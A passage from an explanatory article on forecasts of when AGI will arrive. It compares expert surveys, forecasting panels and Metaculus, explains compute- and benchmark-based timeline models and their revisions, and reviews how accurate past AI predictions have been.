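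Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason, but they point out that the two questions were set up differently. Respondents in the FAOL group first forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then thought of an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated. They therefore had the hardest case they could imagine in mind when they dated full automation. The HLMI group was not asked these earlier questions, and only that group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

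Another pair of answers is also inconsistent. The median estimate was a 10 percent chance that machines could do every task by 2033, but only a 5 percent chance that they could do the job of an AI researcher by then. Doing every task includes doing AI research, so the second chance should be at least as high as the first. Different random groups answered the two questions, so the field's collective opinion was inconsistent even if no individual's was.

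Adamczewski found that people have reported the 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) far more widely than the later date for full automation of labor (FAOL). Readers who see only 2047 don't learn that the survey also produced a later date, which the researchers who ran it cannot reconcile with the first.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and surveys its members about once a month. The panel includes AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, as well as members of the public and superforecasters, who earned that name through accurate forecasts in geopolitical tournaments. The first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), gives a median of 44 minutes spent on each survey, which suggests that panelists think about their answers.

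That report started an argument about what one of its numbers meant. Panelists had predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick a "rapid" scenario for AI progress over a moderate and a slow one as the best match for reality. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes every human software engineer and develops cures for cancer on its own. The average prediction was 23 percent. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement that accompanied the report, instead said that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress by 2030.

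Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who is certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid" and most of the rest "moderate" would answer 23, despite seeing almost no chance that the panel as a whole will call progress rapid. Another might see a 23 percent chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77 percent chance that no one will, and would also answer 23, the average of those possibilities. The same answer can therefore come from someone who confidently expects moderate progress or someone who takes the possibility of rapid progress seriously.

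Connacher Murphy, a co-author of the report, replied that asking how the panel will vote in 2030 lets the institute reward accurate answers, because it can then count the votes. Murphy also defended reading the shares as probabilities, as long as the text made clear that they referred to the best-matching scenario. The institute still changed its wording. By December 2, 2025, the report stated that the average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to say that AI most closely matched the rapid scenario.

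The correction did not address Bouchard's other complaint, that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In that scenario, AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots load dishwashers in some homes. Panelists who expected less progress still had to choose it, and calling it "slow" may have nudged everyone toward faster forecasts. Murphy answered that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. Such disagreement about what AI can do today makes it harder to agree on how far it has to go.

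The panel took up AGI directly in its eighth wave, between April 20 and May 11, 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). This time panelists were asked to estimate the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

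The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that the panel will agree on this before 2100. If it does, the median expert expects agreement by 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

These years are conditional, so the experts' overall chance of agreement by 2050 is 40 percent (half of 80). An overall chance of 50 percent requires a conditional probability of 62.5 percent (50/80). That is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065, so their overall median is about 2057. This estimate is rough because medians from separate questions do not combine exactly.

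The panel's definition is less demanding than HLMI in some respects, because it leaves out physical work and allows high costs. Yet its experts, answering two and a half years later, named a later year than the researchers did in 2023. Some of the difference may come from what the panel has to observe, since a system does not count if a company keeps it private or if most panelists refuse to call it AGI. A single occupation that is hard to automate could also delay agreement for years.

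LEAP has no earlier AGI date to compare with this one, but it has repeated a broader question about what level AI will reach by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale. The statistician Nate Silver devised the scale to rank technologies by their effect on society. It puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed. These figures cover people who answered both times, so changes in the panel's membership don't explain the shifts. Most individual changes were small, with 74 percent of participants staying within one point of their first answer.

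In the later wave, experts gave level 9 a 24 percent chance and level 10 an 11 percent chance, which adds up to a 35 percent chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040. Their AGI answers imply only about a 20 percent chance that the panel will recognize AGI by 2039. Either many of them think AI could transform society without meeting the institute's definition of AGI, or their two sets of answers are somewhat inconsistent.

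The highlights of two later waves give forecasts for worlds with slow or rapid AI progress, but no new date for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth wave, on catastrophes and crime. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth, which ended on July 7, 2026, and dealt with possible benefits.

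### Metaculus and the AI safety leaders

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from the public. Its best-known AGI question has drawn almost 2,000 forecasts. In 2020 the median forecast was that AGI was 50 years away. By February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, forecasters on average gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033. Both dates were two years later than they had been a year earlier.

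The question's four conditions make an awkward definition. One requires general robotic skill, which an AI could lack and still do most office work. But none tests whether a system can work on its own for long stretches or produce new scientific ideas, so an AI could meet all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs. This makes the 2033 date hard to translate into a date for anything planners care about.

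Two groups of superforecasters using the same definition of AGI gave very different timelines. In 2022, a group of 33 gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023, a team called Samotsvety gave about 28 percent by 2030. Timing may explain part of the gap, since ChatGPT came out in between and Samotsvety had moved its own forecast earlier since 2022. Samotsvety's members had also chosen to study AI much more closely than the first group, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from what they learned and how much from whatever drew them to the subject.

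People who work on the dangers of AI give dates close to those on Metaculus. In February 2026, before a summit on AI safety and existential risk, 59 leaders and thinkers in the field were asked when there would be an even chance of AGI, defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Their median answer was 2033, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. Several respondents said they would have named an earlier year for computer work alone, because they expected robots to be the bottleneck.

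This wording closely resembles FAOL, including the condition that machines "could be built" to do a job better and more cheaply than people. The published researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 2116 for FAOL. Replacing "all" with "90 percent" excludes the jobs that are hardest to automate, which probably accounts for many of the 83 years between the two estimates. More than two years of progress in AI explains some more, and the rest presumably comes from differences between the two groups of respondents.

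### Who chose to answer

| Group | Answers from | Milestone | Even chance by | Route into the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | October 2023 | Every task / every occupation | 2047 / 2116 | Invitation to authors; 15 percent took part |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | Panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 | Recruitment to a standing panel |
| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Same | 2047, if before 2100 | Record in geopolitical forecasting |
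| Metaculus users | February 2026 | Four conditions, including robotics | 2033 | Open to anyone |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Over 90 percent of jobs | 2033 | Attendance at a summit on existential risk |

Other groups with a particular interest in the subject also give early dates. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who opted into its 2025 forecasting survey gave a median date of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, the median respondent's best guess for AGI was 2032.

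Grace's survey has the strongest protection against self-selection. Her team wrote to about 20,000 authors, paid respondents around $50 each, and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Of those who started the survey, 95 percent finished it. The 15 percent response rate still leaves room for bias, but not all the measured biases would make the forecast too early. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI sooner than others and were less likely to take part, so a representative sample might have given a slightly earlier year.

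Because the sample was broad, most respondents had given the question little thought, and only 7.6 percent reported having thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people. Respondents know how the technology works, but Grace and colleagues warn that they are not experts in forecasting. The large effect of question wording on their answers also suggests that many made up an answer on the spot.

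By contrast, the summit's attendees had thought about AGI at length, but someone who expects it in 2100 has less reason to build a career on its dangers, and so is less likely to be invited. This selection makes the attendees' agreement weaker evidence than it looks. Metaculus has a milder version of the same problem, because people who forecast AGI there tend to be unusually interested in AI. The early dates could still be right, since people who see a technology coming may be the first to organize around it.

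LEAP avoids some of these problems by recruiting from several professions and including people with proven forecasting skill. But they have shown that skill mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within a few years. Superforecasters have also underestimated recent AI progress by more than AI experts have, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Short-term accuracy hasn't shown whose timelines are more reliable either. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later, and the two groups could agree on the next year's test scores while disagreeing by decades about what would follow.

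## How are timeline models built, and why do their dates keep moving?

Unlike most survey respondents, people who build timeline models show how they arrive at a date, because a model is a calculation. They pick a quantity that has grown steadily, guess how large it will be when a milestone arrives, and calculate how long it will take to get there. Most use either the computing power spent on training AI systems or the systems' results on standard tests, called benchmarks. Anyone can change the inputs and see the date move, often by years, and the inputs that move it most are usually ones nobody has measured.

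### Computing power and the brain

The older models start from the human brain, the only known example of general intelligence. Early forecasters estimated how many operations per second the brain performs and predicted when computers would match that speed. According to the AI Futures Project, Moravec predicted in 1988 that computers this fast would bring AGI in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg each predicted AGI in the late 2020s.

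Even a computer as fast as a brain would need training, so in a 2020 report known as Biological Anchors, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a system as capable as a person. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes her method. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, had taken about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Cotra made several guesses at how many AGI would take, each anchored to a biological fact, and combined them in a weighted average. She then projected the growth of "effective compute", the number of operations available for training, adjusted for better algorithms that get more out of each operation.

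If R is the number of operations AGI requires, C is the number available today, and effective compute grows by g factors of ten a year, then

years to wait = log₁₀(R/C) / g

Suppose AGI requires 10³² operations, nine factors of ten more than GPT-3. If effective compute grows tenfold every three years, AGI arrives 27 years after 2020, in 2047. If it grows tenfold every eighteen months, AGI arrives in 2033. A tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only three years in the first case and eighteen months in the second, so an error in the growth rate can move it much further than a seemingly enormous error about the brain.

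Cotra's median was 2050, but the growth rate in her model turned out to be wrong. Astral Codex Ten credits her with seeing that computing power would drive progress, but considers her date about twenty years too late. By 2022 she had moved it to 2040. The researcher Tom Davidson then added a feedback loop to the model, in which AI takes over a growing share of AI research and speeds it up. His version gave a date in the early 2040s. Both computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed. According to the AI Futures Project, updating those figures without changing the model's structure gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, about a decade earlier.

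Nobody knows how many operations AGI would take, and better data can't settle the number. The brain may be a poor guide, since evolution and engineers work under different constraints.

### Extending a benchmark

The newer timeline models use AI test results as their reference point instead of the brain. Their main source is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR proposed rating AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs.

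METR times paid professionals on most of its tasks, which mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, and its 80 percent horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80 percent. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents typically finish several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

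Horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, so forecasters can extend the trend. If the horizon today is h and it doubles every d months, the time until it reaches H is

t = d × log₂(H/h)

In early September 2026 the newest model on METR's page was Claude Mythos Preview, added that May, with an 80 percent horizon of 3.1 hours. A person works about 167 hours a month. Going from 3.1 to 167 hours is a 54-fold increase, or 5.75 doublings. Counting from May 2026, that would take 23 months (until April 2028) if the horizon doubles every four months, or 40 months (until September 2029) if it doubles every seven.

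Both doubling times have some support. METR's original estimate, based on models released since 2019, was seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on a later update, reports about 3.5 months for more recent models. METR had suspected such an acceleration from the start, but had only six data points to support it.

The starting value of 3.1 hours is less precise than it looks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR estimated a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, or about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and METR couldn't determine the limit of its ability without harder ones. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are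 unreliable.

The choice of success rate matters about as much. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. At the same pace, the 80 percent horizon would take 14 months to reach 4 hours 49 minutes. Two forecasters who quote different horizons may therefore agree completely about the model.

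The dates also depend on the shape of the curve. The AI Futures Project argues that the trend must eventually bend upward, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last. The horizon then reaches a working month after 18 months, instead of the 23 it would take if every doubling took four months, and becomes infinite after 40 months, in September 2029. The steady seven-month trend would only just have reached one month of work by then. METR tested a curve that rises to infinity against data up to March 2025 and found that a plain exponential fitted much better. That is good evidence against a bend in the past data, but it can't rule out a later one.

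Even if an AI reached a one-month horizon as forecast, it would still be unclear what it could do at work. METR compares its timed professionals to new hires or freelancers, who know little about the project they are joining. Unlike most jobs, its tasks come with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and METR has found that AI does worse on messier work.

### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

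The AI Futures Model extends METR's trend and adds factors that the simple formula leaves out. Its builders say that data support only some of its inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

The first stage, the automation of coding, ends with the Automated Coder. The builders start from METR's measured horizons and also use past growth in computing power and staff. They then have to guess which horizon an Automated Coder would have. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the group, at first required an 80 percent success rate on tasks that take a person three years. In April 2026 he lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time and steady growth, that change alone moves the forecast more than six months earlier. The builders also guess how far the trend will depart from steady growth, and how much AI already speeds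 up the people improving it.

In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Even after coding is automated, researchers have to wait for experiments to run, and experiments need scarce computing power. A project that picks better experiments gets more from the same machines. This stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), whose taste matches the best human researcher's. The length of the stage depends on how good AI's taste is when the Automated Coder arrives, how quickly that taste improves, and how much a shortage of computing power slows the project. There is little data on any of these factors.

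The third stage is the intelligence explosion. In the model, progress accelerates only if AI increases research effort faster than each new improvement raises the effort required, a condition that Good's argument left open. Suppose each doubling of ability makes the next one require twice as much research effort. If the improved AI supplies three times as much effort, the next doubling takes two-thirds as long, and progress accelerates. If it supplies only one and a half times as much, the next doubling takes a third longer, and progress slows until someone adds more computers.

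No one has seen an AI project without human researchers, so modelers set the inputs for this stage almost entirely by judgment. The results therefore range from simulations in which superintelligence follows the SAR within months to ones in which the intelligence explosion fizzles out. Lifland puts the chance of superintelligence within three years of an Automated Coder at 60 percent, above the 43 percent from his model runs, partly because the model omits AI's effect on chip design and manufacturing.

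### Five forecasts in nineteen months

The group became well known in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI automates its own research during 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the most likely year, but his median for the intelligence explosion was already 2028. His colleagues gave later dates, and the post suggests reading the story as a fast scenario, at roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

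| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main cause of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | – | Starting point |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 | Starting point |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | Remodelling |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Evidence |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Mostly new methods |
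| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | Evidence |

Only rows with the same milestone are comparable. For example, the 2028 date forecast in April 2025 is for an intelligence explosion, while the late 2029 date forecast in December is for a coding system.

The December 2025 forecast gave later dates mainly because the group rebuilt its model. By the group's own comparison, the new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. The group attributed more of its change of view to better modelling than to developments in AI. The most important correction was to assume that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

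New evidence caused most of the next change in dates. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. METR had enlarged its set of tasks and measured several new models, all of which stayed on the faster trend. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release, which supported the impression of rapid progress. The group's medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) moved about a year and a half earlier.

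By August the authors had come to distrust time horizons as a basis for forecasting. Nobody could say which horizon an Automated Coder should have, or whether any finite horizon would do. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put most weight on coding uplift instead, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 is no help at all, so they extrapolated the excess over 1. If uplift is u today and must reach U, and the excess doubles every d months, then

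t = d × log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated today's uplift at 2, the required uplift at 20, and the doubling time at five months. The uplift above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. That gives an Automated Coder in May 2028. The full model, in which progress speeds up along the way, gives an earlier date.

The new method has a clearer endpoint, but its starting value is hard to measure. Kokotajlo thought 1.04 was about the lowest plausible figure for today's uplift, while Anthropic staff gave an average of 4 in an April 2026 survey. The formula's date moves to spring 2030 with 1.04 and to September 2027 with 4.

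The low figure comes from METR's experiments with software developers. In early 2025, developers took 19 percent longer when they used AI. A later round found a modest speed-up, but METR warned in February 2026 that the result was very weak evidence of the speed-up's true size. Some developers who expected AI to help them a lot had declined to take part, METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and its timings were unreliable for people who ran several AI agents at once. These problems probably made the speed-up look too small. Staff surveys probably make it look too large. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, because of how the questions were framed, and because people find it hard to judge their own speed-up.

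A third method extrapolated AI companies' revenue. With Kokotajlo's parameters, all three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which he found striking and took as some reason for confidence. I would be slower to count this as three confirmations, because he chose the parameters each time and the authors mention the risk of unconscious bias towards their existing views.

 

Two people using the same model can also disagree by years. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90 percent chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030. Lifland gave a 50 percent chance by January 2030 and a 90 percent chance by October 2070. The authors also clarified that they were forecasting how soon each milestone would come if AI developed as fast as technically feasible. Until then, some of them had been making that assumption and others had not thought much about it.

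Kokotajlo's expected wait for the Automated Coder fell from nearly four years in December to fifteen months in August. Forecasters who use evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because they should already have included any change they can foresee. His successive revisions in one direction may therefore mean that he was reacting too slowly to evidence. They may also be due to chance, especially since the revision just before them went the other way.

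### What METR found inside Anthropic

One report influenced the November revision more than anything else. Four METR researchers examined Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and interviewed about 15 of its staff. They published their conclusions on November 5. Mowshowitz quotes them at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published a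 figure of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included models the company had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration, and it attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research. It called that share very uncertain, and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. The AI was mostly assisting researchers, though METR saw signs that it would soon contribute more on its own. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress in the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in that finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

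Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model reported far larger effects, saying they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these answers, which came from informal Slack polls, as very weak evidence. Even accurate answers wouldn't imply that the company progressed 12 times as fast, because a researcher who writes code in a twelfth of the time may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

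METR also gave reasons its main estimate could be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster on those than on others. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. Epoch AI tested for an earlier acceleration, around the arrival of reasoning models, and found one on three of four measures. The fourth, in which models get only five attempts at a problem and no outside tools, showed steady progress. Whether forecasters find an acceleration can therefore depend on which benchmark they use.

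Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

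Critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also question METR's independence, because it can examine a company only with that company's cooperation. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. METR did publish a finding unfavorable to Anthropic, that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

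### From one report to 2027

Five days later, Lifland and colleagues turned METR's estimates into a forecast. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November. By this measure, events were five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although the group had found them behind it on most other measures.

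When the group set its long timelines in December 2025, it assumed that, until AI could fully automate coding, it would speed up research less than previously thought. But METR's report suggested that AI was already speeding up research a good deal.

The authors updated their dates by keeping only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date for the SAR in these runs was February 2027. It moved later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. One extended the recent improvement in research taste, another used staff reports of their own productivity, and a third used Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI could already do.

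Filtering the simulations is a reasonable way to use new evidence if the model is sound. But when a model gives an event less than a 4 percent chance and it happens, the model may be wrong. The few simulations that survive the filter may match the November figure for the wrong reasons, which would make their later dates unreliable. The authors looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion. The simpler methods avoid this problem, but several of them also use Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent data.

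At the low end of the range that would not surprise METR, Anthropic's progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI still accounts for 80 percent of the difference, the speed-up from AI is about 1.24. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected for the year.

All the authors still concluded that the SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a deliberate slowdown, and they gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. Sentinel, a forecasting group, also revised its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported that month in *"I was seriously wrong"*.

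### Evidence from OpenAI

More evidence of acceleration came from OpenAI on November 22, too late to influence the November 10 forecast. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of unseen text. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is below 0.8 for OpenAI's recent models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to training resources, would have suggested a slowdown.

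The factor of seven is so large partly because earlier progress was so slow. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in loss. Models improved greatly in those years, but mostly through training after pretraining, which this measure doesn't capture. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, though OpenAI concedes that it had little unseen text to test on.

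These figures also provide little evidence about whether AI caused the acceleration. OpenAI attributes the steep fall mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The cause matters for timelines because a feedback loop can sustain acceleration by itself, while acceleration driven by investment needs further investment to continue.

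*Research acceleration* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's records of everyday research, estimates that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks and the forecasts built on them greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle with an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied.

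Naam's case about agents' current ability is strong, because an agent that fails at more than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks is nowhere near replacing researchers. His case about growth is weaker when the horizon is measured at lower success rates. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so at that level of reliability the horizon more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's original trend. The comparison is rough, since researchers may give agents different kinds of tasks as the agents improve.

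### A possibility or a baseline

Mowshowitz thinks progress is accelerating and that people should have noticed sooner, since Anthropic had already published estimates of its own speed-up. But he worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as a baseline rather than a possibility. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50 percent, though not far below, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

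His probability is close to the AI Futures Project's, but moving from just under to just over 50 percent changes the headline from "might" to "will probably". The difference hardly matters to a planner who prepares for both outcomes. That month's most alarming forecasts, of an AI takeover within six to twelve months, were further from the general view. Mother Jones found that even most people who work on extreme risks from AI thought such disasters were more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

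## How accurate have past forecasts of AI been?

People have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and every date that has passed was too early. Until human-level AI exists, only forecasts that were too early can be proven wrong. Narrower predictions, such as those about chess titles or test scores, are a fairer test because they can be wrong in either direction. The best-known early ones came true decades late. Since 2022, most of the large errors in forecasts of AI capabilities have been underestimates.

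### Seventy years of dates

In 1957 Herbert Simon, who had built one of the first AI programs with Allen Newell, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, forty years after the prediction. It is harder to say when the theorem prediction came true, because mathematicians have used computers as assistants since the 1970s. A large language model first resolved a fairly famous open problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture, in May 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

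Simon went further in 1965, writing that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. *Life* magazine quoted him in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky said the magazine had misquoted him. Both men generalized from programs that did well on small, tidy problems. Methods that could find a short proof failed on long ones because the number of possibilities multiplies with every step.

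Hans Moravec made a different error, since his hardware forecast held up. In 1988 he estimated that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second and expected a $10 million supercomputer to match it by 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed several years early, but human-level AI did not follow. By the late 1990s he had raised his estimate of the brain's speed tenfold and moved his date for human-level machines to 2040. If computers double in speed every eighteen months, the tenfold increase accounts for only five of those thirty years. He presumably added the rest because he had come to expect slower progress on software and affordable robots.

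In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity in 2045, when the machine intelligence added each year would be a billion times that of all living people. He repeated both dates in a 2024 sequel, and he has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass a demanding Turing test by 2029. Neither date has arrived, and Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 has not ended.

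Kurzweil's reputation therefore depends on his shorter-term predictions, and graders disagree widely about those. In 2010 he graded 147 predictions he had made in 1999 about 2009. He rated 86 percent correct or essentially correct, including some where the technology came a year or two late. He rated only three wrong. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, divided the same text into 172 predictions and had volunteers grade them. They rated about 42 percent true or weakly true, and a slightly larger share false or weakly false. When Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, the volunteers rated more than half false, not counting those they rated weakly false.

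Much of the gap between Kurzweil's grades and the volunteers' comes from how generous the grader is. One of his predictions for 2009 was that people would create most text by speaking to a computer, which was clearly wrong. Others said that a technology would be "common" or "available", and a generous grader can count those as correct if a product was on sale somewhere. The volunteers had less reason than Kurzweil to be generous. Even by their grades, he did respectably for a list of specific claims made ten years ahead. His predictions for twenty years ahead did much worse.

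### A cluster about twenty years away

For *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Kaj Sotala took 95 public statements from a collection assembled by the Singularity Institute and reduced each to a single predicted year for human-level AI. More than a third of those years fell about 15 to 25 years after the prediction. A date twenty years away is close enough to be exciting but far enough off that few people will check it. If forecasters say "twenty years" no matter what year it is, listeners learn very little from the date.

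Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular, cynical theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The writer Kevin Kelly had named this the Maes-Garreau law. If it were true, predicted dates would cluster shortly before the predictors' expected deaths. Armstrong and Sotala found no such cluster, and the gaps between the two dates varied widely. The theory may still describe a few individuals, but it doesn't explain the predictions in general.

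A third finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published data had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala, who agreed with her, had apparently used a column that recorded how each person justified the prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible answer. People still cite the paper as proof that expertise is worthless in AI forecasting, but the data cannot show whether it is.

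The other two findings depend on whose predictions are in the collection, but not on that column. A researcher who thinks human-level AI is two centuries away, or who has no idea, seldom publishes a date, so public statements probably favor early dates. Turning a remark such as "by mid-century, if all goes well" into a single year also takes some guesswork.

### The persuasion tournament

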